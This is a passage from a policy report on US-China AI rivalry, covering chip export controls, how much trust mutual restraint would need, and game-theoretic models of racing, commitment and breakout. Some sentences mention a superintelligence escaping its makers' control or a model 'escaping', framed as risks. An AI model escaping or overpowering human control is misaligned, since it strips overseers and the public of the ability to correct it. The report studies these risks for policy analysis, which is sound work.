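China then turned to controls on AI itself. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. On 16 October it published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) explains that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology that a company has already made public would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

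The draft would do little harm to American labs today, because they are ahead and can already download most of the best Chinese models. It is valuable to Beijing because it would provide the legal power to hold back later models. Beijing could use that power for safety, by stopping the release of a dangerous model's weights. It could also suspend the controls in exchange for concessions, as it did with rare earths.

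### The case that controls buy caution

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants Washington to combine safety talks with controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". According to the news site Domino Theory, he reasons that a large lead would let Americans choose the rules they think best and then press China to adopt them. The argument has four premises if it also includes the claim that Washington can bargain with the controls.

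1. Controls reduce the compute that China can use.
2. Less compute keeps Chinese models further behind.
3. The United States will use the extra time to be careful.
4. China will offer restraint to get the controls lifted, or accept American rules because it is behind.

There is good evidence that the controls limit China's compute. China has about a seventh as much as America, and its companies would have little reason to smuggle chips and rent them abroad if they could get enough at home. The controls probably also slow China's AI development, but the effect looks modest. After more than four years of controls, and despite having much less compute, Chinese labs are only about half a year behind. Nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls. The gap may grow, as Tao (2026) acknowledges in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article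 in the state-run Global Times. She cites a CNBC report that scarcer Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

The third premise has held up worst. Amodei would use the lead for caution, but he doesn't make government policy. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the American think tank SCSP (2026), reports that after the September summit neither side had agreed to slow anything down, and that Trump said he still intended to outpace China. No American rule requires a lab to use any of its lead for testing. A company may choose to, but it also has American competitors close behind, and controls on China don't protect it from them.

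The suspensions of November 2025 show that Washington will give up an export control for something it wants, in that case rare earths. An importer can tell within weeks whether rare earths are arriving, but restraint in AI is much harder to observe. Washington has also never offered chips in exchange for such restraint. In 2024 the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted the controls lifted, and the American side refused to discuss the exchange. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, says Washington should reject "chips for safety" again.

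McGuire's argument also conflicts with the bargaining argument. Washington cannot bargain with controls it keeps in order to stay ahead, and trading them away would give up some of the lead that was supposed to make caution possible. A swap makes sense for Washington only if it values Chinese restraint more than the months it would lose. People who expect AI to be decisive within a few years value those months very highly.

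### The case that controls backfire

*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls export controls "a policy of the past". MacCarthy argues that Chinese leaders don't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time. In his view, they know that Huawei's chips will be worse than Nvidia's for training models for some time, but they prefer that to permanent dependence. He says controls only help Beijing push its companies towards self-sufficiency.

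The controls probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips, by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips that they would otherwise have thought too slow. In September 2023, 11 months after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14 to 16 nanometres at which Washington had hoped to hold Chinese manufacturers. But the controls can't have started the effort, because a processor takes years to develop and China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since at least 2014.

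Low demand for the H200 supports MacCarthy's account of what Beijing wants, but it weakens the case for easing controls. If China would rather wait for Huawei than buy a better American chip it is allowed to have, lifting more controls may not make it dependent on American chips again. If the controls ended that dependence, the loss may be permanent. Bessent is less worried because he thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

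A second argument is that the controls strengthen Beijing's suspicion that safety talks are another form of containment. The American record gives Beijing grounds for that suspicion. CSIS lists choking off China's access to the future of AI among the controls' strategic aims.

The talks continued to produce agreements in 2026 despite new American measures, though, which suggests that this suspicion did not decide Chinese policy. The two governments agreed on the incident channel in September, about two weeks after the agencies' accusation over distillation. In November, three days after the rule on rented chips, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Before that rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal that involved an alleged Chinese spy, and some observers had expected the talks to collapse. MacCarthy correctly predicted that they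 would survive.

Neither of those agreements limits what China can build, however, so Beijing could sign both while believing that Washington wanted to contain it. That suspicion would matter most for a ceiling on training or on self-improving models, but neither government has formally proposed one to the other, so there is no evidence of how it would affect such a negotiation.

### Chips as a condition for talks

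For years Beijing made progress in AI talks depend on looser chip controls, a tactic diplomats call linkage. McGuire still thinks China treats American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap with the United States.

The adviser cited in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* suggested that strong new Chinese models may lead Beijing to drop this demand. The models could mean that China needs American chips less than it did, or that Chinese officials no longer fear negotiating from a weaker position. Either would make talks easier to hold, but the first would also leave Washington with less to offer.

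Beijing has kept some conditions. In August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that Washington must first prove that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted the participants to agree on a line between real security threats and "mere technological competition", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). American safety advocates might welcome the demand for equal rules, since it would require Washington to regulate its own labs. The Trump administration has shown no wish to do so, and the talks went ahead anyway.

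A column in Jewish World Review argued that both governments should keep safety talks separate from the rest of their economic contest. That works for an incident channel, which both sides want for its own sake. But Beijing would probably want something large in return for a limit on development, and chips are the obvious thing to ask for.

### What an offer to relax controls would need

Washington would have to offer something China wants. The H200 chip is no longer enough, because Chinese companies can already apply to buy it and mostly don't. Newer chips or the machines for making them would be more tempting, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

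China would have to believe that relief from chip controls would last. American law makes this difficult because it lets the Commerce Department change export rules without advance notice or public comment. The department blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them three months later. In 2026 it opened sales of the H200 in January and restricted rented chips in November. A Chinese company would take a serious risk by planning its data centres around an American promise.

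Relief from chip controls would be harder to reverse if Congress wrote it into law, but Congress is moving away from granting relief. MacCarthy lists several measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, among them the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. If the act passes, a president who promised Xi relief might be unable to deliver it. A promise approved by Congress would be more believable than any made so far, but it is also much less likely to be made.

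Washington has the opposite worry, because it can't take back chips once they are in China, whereas China could abandon its restraint at any time. Delivering the chips in instalments would limit the loss. If the United States released 50,000 chips each quarter and stopped when China broke its word, it would lose at most one delivery to a violation. After two years, though, China would hold 400,000 chips whatever it did next, and the threat to withhold another 50,000 would be weaker.

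Renting out computing power would solve Washington's problem better than selling chips, because an American company can cut off a rental customer the same day. But Beijing wants its own chips so that Washington can't cut it off, and the November rule makes such rentals harder.

Both sides would also need to agree on what counts as a new restriction. Washington presented the November rule as enforcement of existing controls, while Beijing called it a breach of what the leaders had agreed. A bargain that eased some controls but did not cover loopholes could break down when Washington next closed one, even if China had kept its side.

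## How much trust would mutual restraint need?

If the United States or China limits its own AI, it risks the other breaking their agreement. How much trust it needs to take that risk depends on what it would gain or lose from each outcome. Moderate trust is sometimes enough, but in other cases a government would not limit its AI even if it fully trusted the other to do so.

### When trust can help

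In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing gives a government a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so more trust would only make it surer of getting the payoff of 8 for racing alone. To cooperate in this game, governments need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of many future dealings.

Trust matters in an assurance game, or stag hunt, where C is higher than T and R is higher than S. Each side likes mutual restraint best, but would rather race than restrain alone. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the game with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who surround a stag together will all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but each will stay only if he expects the others to. One might misunderstand the situation, lose control when he sees a rabbit,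 or suspect that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to leave first.

Let p be trust, the probability that the rival keeps its word. A government that restrains gets C with probability p and S otherwise, while one that races gets T with probability p and R otherwise. Restraint is at least as good as racing if

pC + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)R.

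Moving the terms around gives p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S), and therefore

p ≥ (R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T)).

R − S is what a government loses if it restrains while its rival races. C − T is what it loses by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps. In a prisoner's dilemma, C − T is negative, meaning the government gains by breaking the agreement, so no level of trust is high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

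| | C | T | R | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Restraining alone is disastrous | 10 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0.80 |
| Restraining alone costs little | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Racing alone is more dangerous | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |

Lowering S from 0 to −4 raises the trust needed from 0.67 to 0.80. Both governments value mutual restraint as much as before and are no more eager to exploit each other, but they are more afraid of falling behind. If each government's trust in the other were 0.7, both would hold back when S is 0 and race when S is −4. Leaders who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest imply that S is very low, and anyone who believes them will want more trust before holding back.

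Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove states apart more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve without food today may leave a stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he likes venison and trusts his friends. Jervis found that Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in that one weapon. Supporters replied that if the Russians got it first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

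A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. The American lead in models and chips gives Washington some room to do this. But Jervis warned that a state that becomes safe by being much stronger than others gives them reason to fear it. By the same logic, export controls may reduce how much Washington needs to trust Beijing while increasing how much Beijing needs to trust Washington.

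The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who built a theory of trust on these games, defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. That is narrower than p, because a rival with good intentions may still race out of fear. Suppose Washington is 80 percent sure that Beijing prefers mutual restraint, but sees only a 75 percent chance that Beijing would dare to act on that preference. The probability of Chinese restraint is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, below the 0.67 of the starting case.

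Kydd showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. But in a 2005 book he concluded that the Cold War was not mainly a misunderstanding between two peaceful powers, because the United States had good reason to suspect that the Soviet Union wanted to expand.

### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

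In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also threaten any country with colonies or valuable trade.

He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he judged by asking whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether it is better to strike first. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

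Whether AI favours attack or defence seems to vary by field. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. The outcome may depend on who finds the flaws first and how quickly owners install the fixes. In biology, some analysts expect attackers to benefit more, since AI could help them invent new weapons.

The nuclear case matters most to the two governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either could take away the rival's ability to strike back. James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such methods, and others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

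Even a mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can do harm. Jervis points out that before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would favour whoever moved first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the governments had known this, he writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for the enemy's territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

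AI also makes it hard to tell defense from offense, which is Jervis's other variable. An agency that uses a model to find flaws in American software also learns how to break into Chinese computers that run the same software. A rival that knew about the work couldn't tell whether it was meant for defense or attack. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues fear that each country could therefore enter a confrontation expecting to win.

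*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on racing to superintelligence, argues that an attempt to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. It concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. But recognising such a project would not show whether its owner meant to attack, since each government could sincerely say that it wanted superintelligence for protection.

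The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell the two apart. Hacking may come close to this. The dilemma is much milder for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which make it harder to build a biological weapon and threaten no other country.

### A model of cutting corners

Developers can restrain themselves, race, or skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

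A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster for two teams when neither could do better by changing its own level of safety. With µ set at 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for even the largest gap in capability.

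| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. When neither team knows anyone's capability and enmity is 1, a team gains by cutting corners even if the other takes full precautions, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At an enmity of 0.5, it no longer gains by doing so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims.

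More surprisingly, the paper finds that the risk is always lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skip precautions. Governments that want to build trust by exchanging information should therefore be careful about what they exchange. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions should be reassuring, but evidence that it has nearly caught up may cause alarm. The paper acknowledges that secrecy can also make agreements harder to reach, and its model does not include agreements.

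If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. This supports the American argument that a longer lead allows more caution, although a leading American lab's nearest competitor is usually another American lab.

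### Which game are they in?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the paper argues that racing is more dangerous if they are right. To overwhelm every other country's forces and AI systems, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its makers little time to learn how to control it. If they failed, they would lose control of a system stronger than any army. Rivals who saw the project coming might also bomb its data centres. In a war game the paper cites, countries that were behind in such a race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The few people in charge of the system would also be well placed to overthrow their own government.

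The worse a government thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be, the smaller the risk needed for it to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, sole possession of a controllable superintelligence is worth 20, and losing control is worth 0. If q is the chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 20(1 − q), which is less than 10 only if q is above 50 percent. For a government that rates losing control at −100, racing alone is worth 20(1 − q) − 100q, which is less than 10 if q is above about 8 percent. Two leaders could therefore agree that the risk was 20 percent, but the one who thought human extinction much worse than defeat would prefer mutual restraint, while the other would prefer to race alone.

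Even in an assurance game, the trust needed may be very high. The paper's illustrative payoffs amount to C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, which require trust of only 0.11. But the paper also describes a hypothetical American government that would most like nobody to build superintelligence, and that thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of its own. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 percent chance that China will build if America doesn't. It therefore builds, because it prefers a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 percent chance. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10 percent, which means it needs trust above 0.90.

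The authors think that verification far from perfect could be enough because the dangers of a race are so great. That follows from the payoffs in their table, where restraining alone is only slightly worse than joining the race. It doesn't follow from their example, where a country loses more by being second.

Both governments also have to see the game this way. If Trump meant his remark about winning literally, his payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and he would race whatever Xi did. Xi would then have to race too, even if he liked mutual restraint best.

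Others doubt that "race" is the right word. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, says that the United States is sprinting towards superintelligence while China is running a marathon. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University draws a similar contrast in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He describes the American path as "model-centric", meaning that a few companies concentrate resources on making models more capable. He says China treats AI more as infrastructure to spread through industry and public services, and notes that its strategy documents do not explicitly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

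If they are right, an American pause would not simply let China win the AI race. The payoff to the United States from pausing while China continues (S) would be higher than the slogans suggest, so Washington would need less trust in Beijing to accept restraint. Rendall and colleagues worry that by racing anyway, the United States could provoke the competition it fears.

Jervis gives an example of how people can talk themselves into a contest. In 1903 a British army officer considered whether Britain should build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might. An American who asks only whether the United States or China will reach superintelligence first also overlooks the possibility that neither will build it.

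But the different-goals view has weaknesses as a basis for restraint. Chinese labs are pursuing superintelligence even if the state is not. Beijing could also change its mind if an American pause put superintelligence within reach. And a country that thinks only others are pursuing superintelligence may see little reason to bargain over it. According to Rapley, the Chinese authorities' attitude is that Washington is welcome to restrain its own systems if it fears them, but China won't slow down to help.

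Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Lu, makes a more pessimistic argument about military AI. He says the competition is not simply a security dilemma, because both countries hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, not only to preserve what they have. A country with that aim would gain from its rival's restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Which game applies probably depends on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models handle such conflicts, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. That fits the earlier contrast between stopping terrorists and giving up hacking tools. Superintelligence is the hardest to classify because the game depends on how likely leaders think they are to lose control.

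### What each side doubts

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, says the two countries have a "trust deficit" in AI. In this report's terms, they trust each other too little for either to risk restraint, even if both prefer it to a race. Part of the problem is that each doubts the other's intentions. According to Xiao, Americans increasingly see China's AI as a challenge to their whole system, while many in China suspect a US plan to contain them. Each side therefore asks whether any given proposal helps the other.

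Xiao also thinks the two countries differ on how trust develops. Western officials tend to believe that rules and transparency can build it gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more often treat it as a precondition for cooperation. This could deadlock talks on an ambitious agreement, with Washington proposing inspections to build trust and Beijing wanting trust before it allows them. But Beijing doesn't always insist on trust first, since it agreed to the incident channel while distrust was high. Xiao thinks "strategic mutual trust" is unrealistic for now and recommends exchanges about accidents and other technical matters, which require less trust.

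A second doubt is about competence. A government may intend to keep its word and still fail because one of its companies loses control of a model or hides what it is doing. Both countries have had such accidents. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that where trust is low, one side may mistake the other's technical failure for a deliberate act, such as a coordinated attack. AI works so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was.

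Each government also wonders whether the other's negotiators speak for their leader. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, American officials' priority before the September 2026 summit was a joint working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After long delays, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng instead led a meeting that covered AI along with trade and other issues. Beijing could have the same doubt about Bessent, because his proposals sounded more cooperative than Trump's public statements.

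These doubts compound. Suppose Washington is 90 percent sure that Beijing means what it says, 90 percent sure that Beijing can control its own labs, and 90 percent sure that Beijing's negotiators speak for Xi. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is enough for the starting case in the table of payoffs, which requires a probability of 0.67, but not for the case in which falling behind is disastrous, which requires 0.80.

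They also call for different remedies. Better inspections might reveal a secret project, but they would not give a negotiator more authority, and a written mandate from Xi or Trump would not stop a model from escaping.

### How people behave in such games

Laboratory experiments suggest that people need more trust than the formula implies. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. For each game, they paired players at random and secretly made each one either "benign", with the payoffs of an assurance game, or "hostile", with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

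The players chose twice whether to cooperate. The stakes in the first round varied, which gave benign players a chance to show their intentions before the second round. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a cooperator, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone. By the formula, a benign player should cooperate if the other player's chance of cooperating is at least 0.5.

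Kydd's theory implies that two benign players can always find a way to cooperate if the first step has the right stakes, however little they trust each other at the start. When the students had a one-third chance of meeting a benign player, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with first-round stakes in the middle range, where the theory predicts the most cooperation. Pairs cooperated more when the chance was two thirds, but still much less than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes concluded that initial distrust matters more than Kydd's theory implies.

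Students playing for a dollar differ from heads of government, who have advisers, intelligence agencies and much more to lose. But the researchers had made cooperation unusually easy. Unlike American and Chinese leaders, the players knew the exact odds and payoffs and could not misread what the other had done.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game closer to AI development. Their 338 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one in five chance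 of being the last.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. They then searched the data for other patterns, so the remaining results are more tentative. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

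The setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an escaped AI could hurt both countries. That difference might make governments more careful than the players, or tempt each to leave the precautions to the other. If governments respond as these players did, seeing a rival slow down may do more to slow them down than warnings about the danger of AI.

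## Why is a promise of restraint not enough?

More trust helps when two governments doubt each other's intentions, but an agreement can fail even when neither has any doubts. Both sides lose something in a war, so they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why they sometimes don't. The first is that governments hide how strong and determined they are in order to get better terms, so they can misjudge each other. The second, called the commitment problem, is that one government will have reason to break a settlement both would prefer to war, and no authority above states can stop it.

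In Fearon's examples of this problem, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and neither changes its mind. They distrust each other because of their situation. Xi could be certain Trump was sincere and still refuse a deal that the United States would have good reason to abandon once its AI was strong enough.

Fearon is less worried about the stag hunt, where both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. He finds it implausible that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other.

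### A coming shift in power

Suppose one state will soon be much stronger than its rival. It would like to promise generous terms permanently, so that the rival has no reason to attack today. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the rival will have to give in. A rival that foresees this may fight while it still can. Fearon stresses that the declining state may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

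German leaders thought this way about Russia in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

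Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large a shift in power must be for a patient state to prefer war. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, the state prefers to fight once it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. The general threshold is d/(1 − d), where d is the share destroyed. If war would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, so no shift is large enough.

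On this model, two nuclear powers should almost never fight over a coming shift in power, because a nuclear war would destroy too much. But Powell's logic also covers coups and civil wars, and in principle any wasteful step that one side takes to secure its share before its position weakens. Racing on AI fits that description. A government that would never attack its rival's data centres might still race, because racing looks much less destructive than war.

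Either government could see itself as in decline. Washington might fear that China will eventually make enough good chips of its own, and Beijing might fear that American models will speed up American research until nobody can catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) finds in simulations that a country that is behind does much better by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later, which gives it a reason to hurry.

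The United States could try to calm such fears by promising never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how it might make that promise believable. They found that this is difficult if everyone is certain that only the United States will get the new capabilities, and thought it might take both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. It is easier if rivals are unsure what the United States will be able to do, presumably because a rival that might not lose has less reason to take desperate measures.

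Another remedy Fearon mentions is for a rising state to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers once did this when they let rivals gain territory to match their own conquests. In AI, the leader would share or cap its compute, but the United States has refused to do either.

### The advantage of moving first

Fearon illustrates the other form of the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, because each knows the other would do best by breaking that promise.

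Powell shows that a first-strike advantage also amounts to a shift in power, because a state that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, peace breaks down when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its rival does, the same threshold as before.

Fearon doubts that an advantage to attacking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep, which makes any other quarrel harder to settle.

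In AI, the equivalent of shooting first could be a secret training run. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race that ends when one side deploys AGI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the one who deploys gets

(1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

where V is the value of the AI, s is the share of it that goes to the rival, π is the chance that the AI behaves as intended, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of building it. Suppose V and D are both 100 and I is 10. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better than getting nothing once π exceeds 55 percent. If the rival would still get half, π must exceed 73 percent. So a government that expects the winner to take everything will accept a riskier system.

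### How repeated dealings can sustain a promise

Washington and Beijing will deal with each other for a long time, so each can punish the other. A government that breaks its word gains at first, but then its rival stops restraining itself too.

Let cheating go unanswered for k periods, during which the cheater gets T each time. After that both sides race for good and get R. A government that keeps its word gets C in every period. Each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Keeping the promise is then at least as good as breaking it if

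C ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k R,

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

If δ is 0.9, C is 10, R is 4 and T is 14, the right-hand side is 0.4. The promise then holds if the rival responds within eight periods, because 0.9⁸ is 0.43 and 0.9⁹ is 0.39. If T is 40, the right-hand side rises to 0.83, and the rival must respond within one period.

| T | Right-hand side | Longest delay if δ = 0.9 | Longest delay if δ = 0.81 |
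|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 8 periods | 4 periods |
| 20 | 0.63 | 4 periods | 2 periods |
| 40 | 0.83 | 1 period | No promise holds |
| 70 | 0.91 | No promise holds | No promise holds |

If each period lasts three months, eight periods last two years, which might be enough time to notice a breach, argue about it and respond. One period would leave almost no time to argue.

The last column shows why durable governments matter. If each period brings a one in ten chance that a new leader drops the agreement anyway, future cooperation is worth less, and δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81. That halves the permissible delay when T is 14 and makes the promise worthless when T is 40, even though nobody has become greedier.

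Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) uses a similar model and finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. In the example with T at 14, suppose an agreement is worth 12 to one side and 8 to the other. The favoured side would keep its word even if cheating went unanswered for 15 periods, but the other would keep its word only if cheating went unanswered for no more than four. A government that barely accepts a formula for limiting compute is therefore more likely to break it.

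Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unable to enforce. That may be part of why neither Washington nor Beijing has formally proposed a ceiling on AI development to the other, though they have agreed on an incident channel.

Governments must also be able to recognise cheating before they can punish it. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) stressed the ability to tell cooperation from defection, which is hard when the activity is software running in a rival's data centre.

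Repeated dealings can support a promise between countries whose relative strength is stable, but they can undermine one when a large shift in strength is coming. Tingley, a political scientist, examined bargaining in which one side expects to grow stronger. The more likely the two sides are to keep dealing with each other, the more the relatively weakening side stands to lose later, and the more reason it has to fight now.

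### When a breakout ends the contest

The formula assumes that the rival can eventually respond. A breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to racing that wins a lasting lead, could make a response impossible. Fearon says no amount of repetition can help the gunslingers, because the victim of a broken promise may not be alive to punish it.

Suppose cheating has only two possible results. Either the rival stops it in time and both race, or the cheater gets away with it for good. For a promise to hold, the chance that the rival stops the cheating must be at least (T − C)/(T − R), the same ratio as before. With the earlier numbers, that is 40 percent if T is 14 and 83 percent if T is 40. This condition no longer includes δ, so governments that care more about the future are no more likely to keep the promise, because a successful cheater would keep the gain permanently.

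*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to an AI pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. Under its illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

In Gan's example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This is encouraging for Americans who want to slow down, because it suggests that a six-month lead could allow a delay of more than six months.

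Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly restarted would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed. With less time to respond, the two countries must spend more on monitoring. In this example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months.

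Catching up need not be decisive, though. In one version, the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, because the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. The breakout helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead for something. A breakout by the leader could be more dangerous because the leader would start ahead. Gan assumes how long a breakout by the leader would take rather than deriving it.

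Analysts disagree about whether a lead in AI could end the contest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country that alone built superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others. Other countries could then no longer hold it to its earlier treaties. The essay concludes that rivals might attack before that happened, even if they would willingly accept a superintelligence whose owner they could trust.

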